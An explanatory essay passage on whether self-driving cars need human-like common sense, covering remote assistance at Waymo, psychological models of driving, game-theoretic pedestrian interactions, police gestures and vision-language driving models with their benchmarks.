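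Remote helpers are comparable to dispatchers when a car is waiting in a parking bay, but not at a junction, because a trucker who can't reach a dispatcher will still move out of the way of an ambulance. Smith counts a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. By that test, some of Waymo's cars fell short of Level 4 on the evening of the blackout, even though they drove without help for most of the day.

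Cummings told reporters that the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### The figure that would settle it

Waymo is right that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since many requests are only precautions. The figure that matters is how often a car would have made a mistake or stayed stuck without a person's answer. Markey asked for something close to this: the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and the proportion in which human input changed the car's driving plan.

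If a car sent a request every five miles and one answer in a hundred changed its plan, the fleet would depend on human judgement every 500 miles, or 8,000 times in a week of four million miles. If the fleet depended on that judgement only once every 100,000 miles, the weekly total would be 40, and a person who drove 800,000 miles in a lifetime would need such help eight times. Waymo's 70 agents could staff either fleet, although the first would routinely rely on human understanding and the second would hardly rely on it at all.

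A company could measure how often its cars need the help they get by recording what each car was about to do before the human's answer arrived, then having experts review a random sample. Waymo told the commission that only expert review can establish with certainty whether a stopped car needed the help it got. A company would also have to publish its crash rate and number of long stops on the same roads. Otherwise it could lower the figure by making its cars guess more often or by avoiding difficult streets.

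California's new rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, set standards for remote staff and require data on cars that become immobilised. The data should make another evening like December 20 easier to study, but it won't show how often a ten-second answer from remote staff kept a car from making a mistake.

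## Whether human drivers reason their way through novel situations

The argument that safe driving needs broad understanding rests on the assumption that people handle strange situations by reasoning about them. Fu and colleagues wrote that human drivers can always solve rare cases "with skill and ease via their experiences and common sense", but gave no data on human drivers. Psychologists have studied for decades how much of driving is thought and how much habit, and their findings only partly support the assumption.

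### When a driver has to think

In 1971 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level the driver chooses a route. The tactical level covers manoeuvres such as turning, overtaking and keeping a distance, and the operational level covers the steering wheel and pedals. Decisions at one level normally determine those at the level below, so the route determines the turns and the turns determine the steering. Schaap (2012), in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, explains that a surprise can reverse this. A blocked junction prevents the turn and forces the driver to find another route. On a slippery road, the driver ignores the route until the car is under control again.

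Michon's levels describe what the driver is doing, but not how much thought it takes. Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds of behavior by how consciously people control them. In skill-based behavior, people act smoothly without conscious attention and can't explain how they do it, which is the problem Levy and Murnane took from Polanyi. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can usually state. In knowledge-based behavior, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal, think of possible plans, and predict their effects from an understanding of how things work. Cummings's scale from skill to expertise extends this scheme.

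Schaap reproduces a grid by Hale, Stoop and Hommels that combines the two schemes:

| | Route | Manoeuvre | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Finding the way in an unfamiliar area | Controlling a skid | A novice's first lesson |
| Rule-based | Choosing between familiar routes | Passing other vehicles | Driving an unfamiliar vehicle |
| Skill-based | The daily commute | Crossing a familiar junction | Handling the car on curves |

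How novel a situation is depends on the driver. A skid that forces most people to think is routine for a rally driver.

Drivers can handle some novel situations without reasoning through them. Schaap describes the psychologist James Reason's extension of Rasmussen's scheme, in which a person whose routine fails first looks for a rule that will get things back to normal. A driver who meets a mattress in the lane can use the rule for any large object, and has to reason only when no rule fits.

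People find that last step difficult. Rasmussen quotes operators from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, who told Congress they had been trying to decide which of several procedures covered what was happening, although nobody had written one that did. A control room is very different from a car, but these operators were trained and had far more time than a driver has, and they still kept looking for a rule.

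### How much drivers do by habit

Basic control of the car can become automatic after as little as a month of practice, according to research that Schaap cites. The habit is then hard to undo. In a 1994 experiment by Korteling, drivers in a simulator had to turn the wheel right to go left and left to go right. They couldn't unlearn their normal steering during the experiment and kept running off the road.

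Habit can also take over decisions about where to go. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home may get distracted and follow the usual route. Many drivers have arrived somewhere with no memory of the last few miles, which researchers call driving without awareness. Schaap cites Wagenaar's view that average drivers aren't conscious of their actions until they have a problem to solve. But forgetting a stretch of road doesn't prove that the driver was unaware of it at the time. We would also expect habit to be enough on a familiar road.

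Hazard-perception tests address the question more directly. People watch films of traffic and respond when they see a danger developing, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road. Experienced drivers generally respond sooner than new ones. New drivers already know that pedestrians step into the road, so the difference is practice in where to look and what to look for.

Practice doesn't improve every driving skill. Schaap describes a 1991 comparison by Duncan, Williams and Brown in which drivers with less than a year's experience kept better following distances than drivers with at least five years' experience, and were more likely to brake at a safe distance from a junction. The researchers' explanation was that someone can follow too closely every day without crashing, so the bad habit never gets corrected.

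### Response times in emergencies

Sudden emergencies leave little time for thought. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) puts drivers' average response time at 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. It also describes 80 simulated collisions between cars that were hidden from each other until late, nearly all involving a left turn across oncoming traffic. The cars collided an average of 1.65 seconds after coming into view, which would have left a typical driver 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve. In a simulator study described in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), drivers needed only 0.7 seconds on average to recognise an obstacle and start steering.

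Nobody carefully compares several plans in that time. Schaap counts emergency braking for a child as conscious behavior, but a driver can be conscious of braking without having reasoned about it. Markkula (2014) saw clear difficulties with the idea that emergency control is a separate kind of behavior with its own brain circuits.

Extra seconds don't always help drivers avoid a crash. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered unexpectedly into the driver's lane. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) report in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that people typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to steer. When it cut across steeply, most escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they usually passed it on the shoulder side. But when it headed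 for them at a medium angle, most crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell where it would go.

So the speed of emergency responses is good evidence that drivers don't reason on the spot, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on understanding, as the softball example showed.

### When drivers do reason

People clearly reason when they have time. A driver who finds a road closed works out a detour. A driver who sees a hand-painted board reading "bridge out" believes it, even though it doesn't look like an official sign. Someone stuck in a long queue may guess that there has been a crash and turn off. Drivers also work out what other people intend. No one seems to have counted how often drivers do any of this, or how often they simply follow the car in front.

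Mental distraction provides a more direct test of whether skilled driving is purely automatic. Schaap cites research by Young and Stanton in which mental workload affected how highly skilled drivers carried out even the well-practised parts of the task. Extra mental work shouldn't interfere with a purely automatic skill, so driving still takes some mental effort after a lot of practice. That effort may go into searching the scene and keeping track of it, however, rather than into reasoning about causes and purposes.

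Liu and Feng gave a hundred hours or less for learning to drive, which adds at most 0.1% to the roughly 100,000 hours a 17-year-old has been awake. The natural explanation for learning so quickly is that learners already have most of what they need, including the knowledge that children chase balls and that cones on a truck are cargo.

This is a strong argument that driving draws on what people learned elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the important part is common sense. During those 100,000 hours, new drivers also learned to recognise objects, judge distances and predict how things move, and they spent many of those hours walking, cycling and riding in cars. They crash much more than experienced drivers, so general knowledge alone doesn't make them safe. The small number of lessons they need is evidence of how efficiently people learn, not of what a trained driver must be able to do. A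 company can use a very inefficient learner, because it can copy the result to every car.

### Intelligence and crash risk

If safe driving depended heavily on general reasoning, we might expect people who reason better to crash less. But a link between test scores and crashes would be hard to interpret, because people with higher scores also tend to have safer jobs, newer cars and more money.

Attention matters too, especially among older drivers, who tend to crash more if they take in less at a glance while dividing their attention between tasks. Research on brain injury and disease also emphasizes attention. *Effectiveness of a time to fixate for fitness to drive evaluation* (Miljković and Sodnik, 2022) used a simulator to assess 56 neurological patients by how long they took to look at children who had started to cross the road. The test evaluated fitness to drive by how quickly patients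 noticed a hazard, and did not measure crashes or reasoning.

Crash rates by age also suggest no simple link between reasoning ability and safe driving. Teenagers score about as well as anyone on tests of abstract reasoning, but they have some of the worst crash rates because they are inexperienced and take risks.

It is hard to establish whether general intelligence predicts safe driving after controlling for attention and age, because a study would have to measure intelligence, attention and miles driven in the same people. Even finding no independent effect would do little to settle whether safe driving requires common sense, because intelligence tests measure differences between people, and nearly every licensed driver knows that a child may run into the road after a ball. If all drivers have enough common sense, differences in test scores won't predict crashes, even if common sense is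 essential.

### Models of human response

Researchers who build working models of drivers have to specify exactly what a driver needs. Waymo uses such a model as the standard for its simulated conflicts. The model represents a reference driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) says Waymo bases this driver's response time on people who were watching the road when a conflict began. The faster the signs of danger build up, the sooner the reference driver responds. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening the response time, and it uses a shorter time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

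In real traffic, it is often unclear when to start timing a driver's response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) suggests starting when the first surprising evidence appears and treating the response as a gradual build-up of such evidence. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), once the reference driver responds, it brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum and can also swerve.

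This model doesn't represent what a ball or a cone is for. It doesn't need to, because the test covers only how a driver responds after somebody else has caused a conflict. But good human drivers also prevent many conflicts, for example by slowing down outside a school. A car can beat the reference driver in every test and still be worse than a person at preventing conflicts.

Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, model this earlier stage using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, people choose the plan that will bring the observations they want and expect, with as little surprise as possible. The model gives each plan a score called expected free energy, and picks the plan with the lowest:

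    G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D_KL(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

- π is a plan, here a sequence of actions over the next four seconds.
- E is an average over the ways things might turn out.
- o is what the driver would observe, and P(o) is high for things the driver wants, such as travelling near the speed limit without a collision.
- s is the true state of the road, including anything hidden.
- Q(s|π) is the driver's belief about that state before the observation, and Q(s|o,π) is the belief after it.
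- D_KL measures how much the observation changes the belief.

The first term favours plans that achieve the driver's goals, and the second favours plans that give the driver information. Suppose a parked bus may be hiding a pedestrian, and one look would show whether it is. If the driver puts the chance of a pedestrian at p, the information from looking is worth −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). This is 0.50 when p is 20 percent and zero when the driver is certain that nobody is there.

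Engström and colleagues simulated such a scene with a speed limit of 10 metres per second. With p at 20 percent, the simulated driver slowed down. When it could also move sideways, it shifted left and saw behind the obstacle after about two seconds instead of three, so it could speed up again sooner. With p at zero, it drove past at full speed, as a novice or a drunk driver might. When the same model was used to simulate a driver with a reason to look at a phone, the driver glanced back at the road more often in a narrower lane, as real drivers do when driving gets harder.

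The model captures caution well without any general reasoning, but the researchers supplied the 20 percent figure. The equation takes as given the common sense in dispute, such as knowing that a bus may hide a pedestrian or that a ball may mean a child is nearby. Engström and colleagues also doubt that skilled drivers compare many plans in everyday traffic. They think experienced drivers largely learn to "see" the right action, which the model does not include.

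Schumann and colleagues extended the model to emergencies. The simulated driver keeps to its plan until enough surprise has built up, then looks for a new one. It starts by assuming that other drivers will obey the rules, and drops the assumption when one doesn't. After tuning the model on two kinds of emergency, they tested it on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. They compared its responses with the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator. The model crashed in roughly the same situations as the people did, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

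The model therefore transferred to a new emergency without broad knowledge of the world, though the researchers had written the relevant traffic rule into it for each scene. It also suggests that people crash partly because they consider too few plans. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many, its collision rate with the car coming at a medium angle fell from 82 to 52 percent. A computer can easily consider more plans than a person under pressure, so a car might do better than people in such emergencies without understanding any more than they do. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds emotion to the model, another human influence that a car needn't copy.

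### Whether a machine needs the same method

Michon expected a machine to drive by rules. In 1987 he proposed developing the intelligence for a robot driver that could pass a driving test in 2000, starting from a list of about 1,700 elementary driving tasks. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken (1992) called the proposal "somewhat exalted and farfetched" and recalled that experts met it with disbelief. Their own project was an electronic assistant for human drivers, designed for a simplified "Small World" of junctions, bends and roundabouts where the only other road users were cars. Even a long list of tasks covers only what drivers normally do, and Rasmussen's knowledge-based behavior applies to the situations it leaves out.

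People seem to reason about some novel situations, mostly when they have time, but that doesn't mean a car has to. For example, a map can already replace a person's inference about where a snow-covered lane marking is. Cars can do without such reasoning in general only if other methods produce safe actions in the scenes where people now reason, and a low average crash rate can't show that they do.

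A car approaching the hand-painted "bridge out" board could read it, receive the closure in a map update, or detect that the road ahead is missing and stop. Any of these would be enough if it worked about as reliably as a human driver reading the board. But the map update helps only if somebody has reported the closure, and to rely on detecting the gap, the car must do so from far enough away to stop, even at night and at full speed.

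The car also needs something like human surprise to signal that its usual response no longer fits. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes that a driving system could calculate surprise on board. That would help when another driver does something odd, but not when the car has mistaken wet concrete for finished road.

Finally, if the car stops at the board and a remote worker reads it, the service still relies on the worker's general reasoning, even though the car managed without it.

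## Dealing with pedestrians, police and other drivers

People react to an approaching car. A pedestrian may walk if the car slows and wait if it speeds up, so the car must account for its own next move when predicting what people will do.

### The freezing robot

A robot that doesn't account for how people will react to it can get stuck in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings become complicated enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves, although there is usually a way through.

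One difficulty is that forecasts of people's movements become less certain further into the future. If a planner forecasts each person separately, the areas where people might be in four seconds can cover a whole corridor. Engineers tried to solve this with more precise forecasts, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect ones wouldn't be enough. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot may leave no gap. They would probably move apart to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't find that route.

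Trautman's method forecasts the paths of the robot and the people around it together. It samples many combinations of paths and gives little weight to any combination in which two paths come too close. Combinations in which two people move apart then become likely, so the robot can head for the gap between them.

Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person's movements separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The software's model of people included little more than how they usually walk, where they might be going and that they avoid collisions. Driving a car is harder because a car is much faster and heavier than a cafeteria robot, and mistakes are more serious.

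### A crossing as a game

Trautman's method relies on people making room. Some may refuse if they gain by it, and researchers use game theory to analyse such conflicts. Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing without lights at the same moment. This table gives invented results for each, measured in seconds of delay, with the pedestrian's first:

| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
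| **Pedestrian crosses** | −1,000,000, −100,000 | 0, −5 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

A crash is far worse for both the pedestrian and the car than any delay. Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

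If being hit is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 1,000,000 seconds, and waiting takes five seconds, crossing is better only when the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 200,000. Some human drivers are drunk or looking at their phones, so a careful pedestrian waits. But if everybody knows that a car always yields, that chance is zero and crossing is always better.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses this kind of reasoning to predict how driverless cars would change city streets. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes the result in an imagined 2050. Pedestrians cross wherever they like, as long as the cars have room to brake, and cyclists ride in the middle of the lane. Driverless cars become so slow in dense city centres that some people walk or cycle instead.

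*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) models the same conflict as a series of moves. A car and a pedestrian head toward the same point on a grid, each moving one or two squares per turn. A computer can work backwards from the possible endings to find the best choice at every distance. Each side becomes more likely to yield as it nears the collision point, but a small chance remains that neither will. This gives pedestrians a reason to wait, so the car can make progress.

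Camara and Fox reject programming a car to hit somebody occasionally. They consider milder penalties that a car could use more often, such as sounding its horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. In the table above, a horn blast that bothers a pedestrian as much as a ten-second delay would deter them only if the car used it more than half the time.

Realistic numbers for such a table are also hard to find. When Camara and Fox had pairs of people walk towards each other in a laboratory, the volunteers behaved as though a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. Volunteers who met a car in virtual reality cared almost entirely about avoiding a collision.

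### Whether people take advantage

Millard-Ball's prediction has several weak points. Pedestrians can exploit a driverless car's caution only if they can tell that it is driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, though in some cities people already recognise a Waymo by the sensors on its roof. The table also omits the social penalties for stepping out in front of a car. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment on whether bystanders or the threat of punishment discourage people from exploiting cautious cars.

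Robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians either. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*. Waymo didn't admit to breaking any law, but said it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians. Some of Fowler's friends complained instead that the cars were too careful on quiet streets.

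People do block robotaxis on purpose, but the best-known cases have little to do with crossing the road faster. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver couldn't have driven into them either, but might have backed away or frightened them off by edging forward.

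There seems to be no reliable count of such incidents, or of how often pedestrians step out in front of driverless cars compared with other cars. Waymo's growth suggests people aren't stopping its cars all the time. But driverless cars are still a small part of traffic, and Millard-Ball was writing about cities where they are the norm.

### Hesitation and small signals

A car that yields too readily can also end up in the bottom right of the table, where both sides wait. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, who study how people interact, looked for such moments in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes one. A family of four was standing at the kerb, and the adults waved an approaching car on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family gave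 up waiting and began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back.

The car needed to recognise the wave as an offer and accept it quickly. Drivers make many such offers by slowing a little early or creeping forward. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) explains that people combine movements like these to make requests, show urgency, and make or accept offers.

These videos show what can go wrong but not how often, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload. All the footage dates from 2023 or earlier. Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States and still finds them awkward at four-way stops, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). The cars take a long time to decide whether to go, then sometimes start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and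 has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode", since other people have to interpret even a stopped vehicle, and that the vehicle should go at once if they make room for it.

### Estimating how generous a driver is

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, try to give a car some of this skill with a single number. They borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much a person cares about someone else's reward relative to their own:

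    U = cos(φ)·r_self + sin(φ)·r_other

- U is what the driver tries to maximise.
- r_self and r_other are the rewards to the driver and to the other person, for such things as saving time and avoiding a crash.
- φ (phi) is the driver's orientation. It is 0° for someone who is purely selfish, 45° for someone who weighs both rewards equally and negative for someone who wants to beat the other person.

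Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming driver slows down, that driver loses three seconds and the waiting car saves ten. The driver will yield if 10·sin(φ) is greater than 3·cos(φ), which is true when φ, the driver's orientation, is above about 17°. The waiting car can't measure φ directly, so it predicts the driver's path for several values of φ and checks which prediction best matches what the driver is doing. If the best match is a generous driver, the car can plan to turn.

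Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on a Californian highway. Compared with predicting each driver separately, modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error by only 5 percent. Assuming a fixed level of concern for others reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the estimate of that level during the merge reduced it by 25 percent. Estimating the drivers' attitudes therefore helped much more than just treating merging as a game.

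But the people in those recordings were responding to other human drivers, and they might treat a driverless car differently. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) mentions a worry that drivers will gradually learn to bully cooperative driverless cars. It also notes that the two rewards are hard to separate, because both drivers benefit from avoiding a crash. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) says that solving such games takes long and complex computations, which is a problem for a car that has to act at once.

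The estimate also doesn't include the driver's reason for slowing down. A driver looking for a house number may follow the same path as one letting the car turn. A human in the car's place might notice the driver looking at the houses and wait to turn.

### Cars with no visible driver

People mostly seem to manage without eye contact with a driver. If they needed it, driverless cars would confuse them even when the cars drove well. Researchers have tested this by hiding the driver in a costume that looks like a car seat. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) watched 67 people encounter such a car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People who noticed no driver still managed smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. That makes sense, since pedestrians often can't see a driver through glare or in the dark and have to judge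 by the car's movement anyway.

People also signal to cars that have no driver. In a similar British experiment, *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) found that some pedestrians gestured at the car, apparently to show that they meant to cross or to thank it. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested displays on the outside of a car that showed what it was doing, what it had detected and what it would do next. Such displays can show a pedestrian that the car is about to stop, but they don't help the car interpret a pedestrian's wave.

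### Police directing traffic

A police officer can overrule the traffic lights, so a self-driving car has to recognise and obey the officer's gestures as well as avoid hitting the officer.

Gesture recognition usually starts by finding each person in the camera image. A neural network then locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. The software tracks these joints over several frames, because a single image of a raised arm could show either a signal to stop or the middle of a wave. Another network, trained on labelled examples, classifies the movement. In 2022, Camara and Fox wrote that software could already find body positions and head directions in many cases, but that recognising a sequence of actions, such as a wave, was still a research problem.

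After classifying a gesture, the car has to work out who it is for and whether to obey it. An officer may hold back one lane with one hand while waving on the next lane with the other. A uniform and a position in the middle of the junction suggest authority, but a passer-by may also direct traffic after a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if someone other than an officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer sends it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

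Waymo had to recall its cars in November 2026 because of how they responded to people directing traffic at junctions. According to Claims Journal, one car followed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals and reports that the recall covered Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo finished updating the cars' software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

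The two accounts suggest that the car stopped following the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. A person knows that an officer behind a passing bus is still there and that an order to stop still applies. Engineers can program a car to remember the order, but they have to decide when the order expires, because an officer may drive away without waving the car on. A fixed time limit would sometimes be too short or too long. A person would look for other clues, such as whether the traffic lights were working again and other drivers had started to move.

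### The traffic break

On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind the California Highway Patrol running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to pass. Rivers reports that it went briefly onto the shoulder, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. California's freeway ban, which was mainly about closed lanes, came five days later.

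Hogan was confused on first meeting a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasoning that an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed. Hogan was using common sense in a situation with no familiar rule. But a car could do the same with a rule never to overtake a police car that is weaving across the road with its lights flashing. Engineers can easily write that rule now that they know about the problem, but all Waymo's earlier driving hadn't prevented the mistake.

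### Firefighters' complaints

Firefighters complained about robotaxis before the highway patrol did. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke a window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. By August, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in her department's way. Human drivers block fire engines too, though no comparable count seems to exist. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, and the driver will usually understand and do it.

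California has since changed its rules. From July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which solves the problem of having no driver to ticket. New state regulations also give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency workers and let officials order cars out of an area. Emergency dispatchers waited longer than that during the San Francisco power cut, so faster answers should help a lot, but a person at the company still has to understand what the firefighters need.

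### How far prediction can go

Learned prediction probably handles most exchanges in traffic, because most are repetitive. People hesitate at kerbs and creep forward at stop signs every day, and a large fleet records many examples. A model doesn't need to represent what a driver is thinking to learn that a car creeping forward usually goes next. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is consistent with this, though that rate wouldn't reflect an awkward encounter like the one with the family at the kerb.

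A police officer who raises a hand is telling drivers what to do, and a model could predict the officer's movements perfectly and still get the instruction wrong. Intent can also be hard to infer from movement. A man who walks in front of a car may be crossing the road or trapping the passenger, and at first his path is the same either way. Improvised agreements between drivers can depend on words that nobody has used in quite that way before. For example, two drivers who meet beside a badly parked van may agree through their windows that one will back up if the other pulls into a driveway.

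People can communicate with a Waymo by moving, and one car followed an officer's directions until the officer was hidden. Brooks therefore goes a little too far when he argues that bystanders and the car can't cooperate because they can't communicate as they could with a human driver. But a bystander can't explain to the car that it should pull onto the pavement to let an ambulance past. Somebody would have to reach Waymo's remote staff, who can give a car new instructions.

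Brooks contrasts this with the warehouse robots made by his company, Robust AI, which anyone nearby can grab and redirect. That works in a warehouse because the people who can reach the robot generally have a right to be there. A car on a public street needs a way to decide whom to obey, or it would also obey the two men who stopped the Waymo to pester its passenger.

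## Whether vision-language models handle rare scenes

Waymo now uses a vision-language model (VLM) for situations such as a police officer's hand signals. A VLM is trained on images and text, and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the VLM gives the driving software "hints" in situations far outside its usual training data. The hope is that the VLM has learned from text about things the fleet has rarely encountered.

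Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. Lidar detects an obstacle with a gap beside it wide enough to drive through, but most people would stop well short of the fire or turn round.

### A burning car in three designs

Waymo runs a fast model and a slow one side by side. The fast model handles perception, using cameras, lidar and radar. The slow one is a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. It works from camera images. In this case it would recognise the fire and signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A further component combines the two models' outputs and handles prediction and planning.

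Waymo doesn't publish the VLM's size or delay, but says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone. So the fast model has to keep the car safe until the VLM's hint arrives. Separate software checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that risks a collision. As with advice from remote staff, this check probably wouldn't help if the VLM missed the fire, because a path through the gap wouldn't hit anything and may not break any law.

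The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began putting a similar pair of models in customers' cars in 2024, though a human driver still has to supervise them.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles the whole driving task in one network. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model built on the small Gemini 1.0 Nano-1 model. EMMA receives camera images, the car's recent positions and a route command such as "turn left". It outputs only text, including the coordinates of the car's path. Before giving the path, it can describe the scene, list the important objects and their positions, describe what they are doing and choose one of 12 kinds of driving decision. For the burning car, it might write that a vehicle is on fire 30 metres ahead and that its own car should stop, then give coordinates for stopping. EMMA can't use lidar or radar, and it needs more computing power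 than a conventional system.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that writes a short explanation of its decision, such as that it is stopping because a burning car blocks the lane. A second part of the network then refines random noise into a path in five steps, taking account of the explanation. NVIDIA trained and tested the model on data from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, including 700,000 clips labelled with the reasons for the driver's actions.

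Writing the explanation takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds. At 72 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in those 70 milliseconds, so the delay is tolerable for an explanation of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The car would travel 14 metres while the model wrote an explanation ten times as long. NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful workstation processor, and a cheaper computer in a car could be slower.

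A large model can also help without running in the car. Waymo trains very large "Teacher" models, then trains smaller "Student" models to reproduce their output, a process called distillation. Waymo's simulator can alter a recorded scene in response to written instructions, and a "Critic" model searches driving records for mistakes. A Teacher could supply safe responses to many simulated fires, and the Student could learn to turn round without being able to describe a fire. Distillation avoids the large model's delay on the road, but the Student learns only from the Teacher outputs used in its training. If those included no responses to fires, the Student might not learn how to respond to one.

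Waymo combines this approach with its fast and slow models, because the Students in its cars have the same structure as the large models.

### What the tests measure

The simplest test is to ask a model questions about pictures of traffic. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on questions about cause and effect. A correct answer shows that a model can produce the relevant fact, but not that it would drive accordingly.

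A model may answer a driving question correctly without using the image. DriveBench, a test that Xie and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions with the images damaged or missing. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) summarises the DriveBench finding as vision-language models answering driving questions from the text instead of the image. A question about what a car should do at a junction often has one likely answer whatever the image shows, so good scores on such questions are weak evidence that a model would recognise a burning car.

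Replaying a driving log tests a model's driving more directly. The model receives recorded images and proposes a path, which researchers compare with what a good driver did. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main public dataset of this kind for rare scenes. When the researchers tried their selection method on 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving, automatic filters kept 0.1 percent, and people then discarded 70 percent of that. The dataset has 4,021 clips, totaling about 12 hours, and its categories cover animals in the road, people in uniform directing traffic, floods and roadside fires.

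Several responses to such a scene can be reasonable, so human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10 for each. The model's path gets the full rating if it stays close enough to a rated path, and less as it strays:

    score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

- s is the raters' score for the path.
- e is the distance between the model's path and the rated one, divided by the allowed distance. The test uses the sideways or lengthways figure, whichever is worse.

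A car that starts at 11 metres per second or more may be up to 1.8 metres to the side of a rated path at the five-second mark without losing points. If it is 2.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, it scores 6.0. The test takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

That minimum score hides the worst mistakes. A model that handles nine scenes perfectly and drives into a crowd in the tenth still averages 9.4. The test also gives the model a route command, which Xu and colleagues based on where the recorded car went over the next ten seconds. If that car turned to avoid a fire, the command already contains much of the answer.

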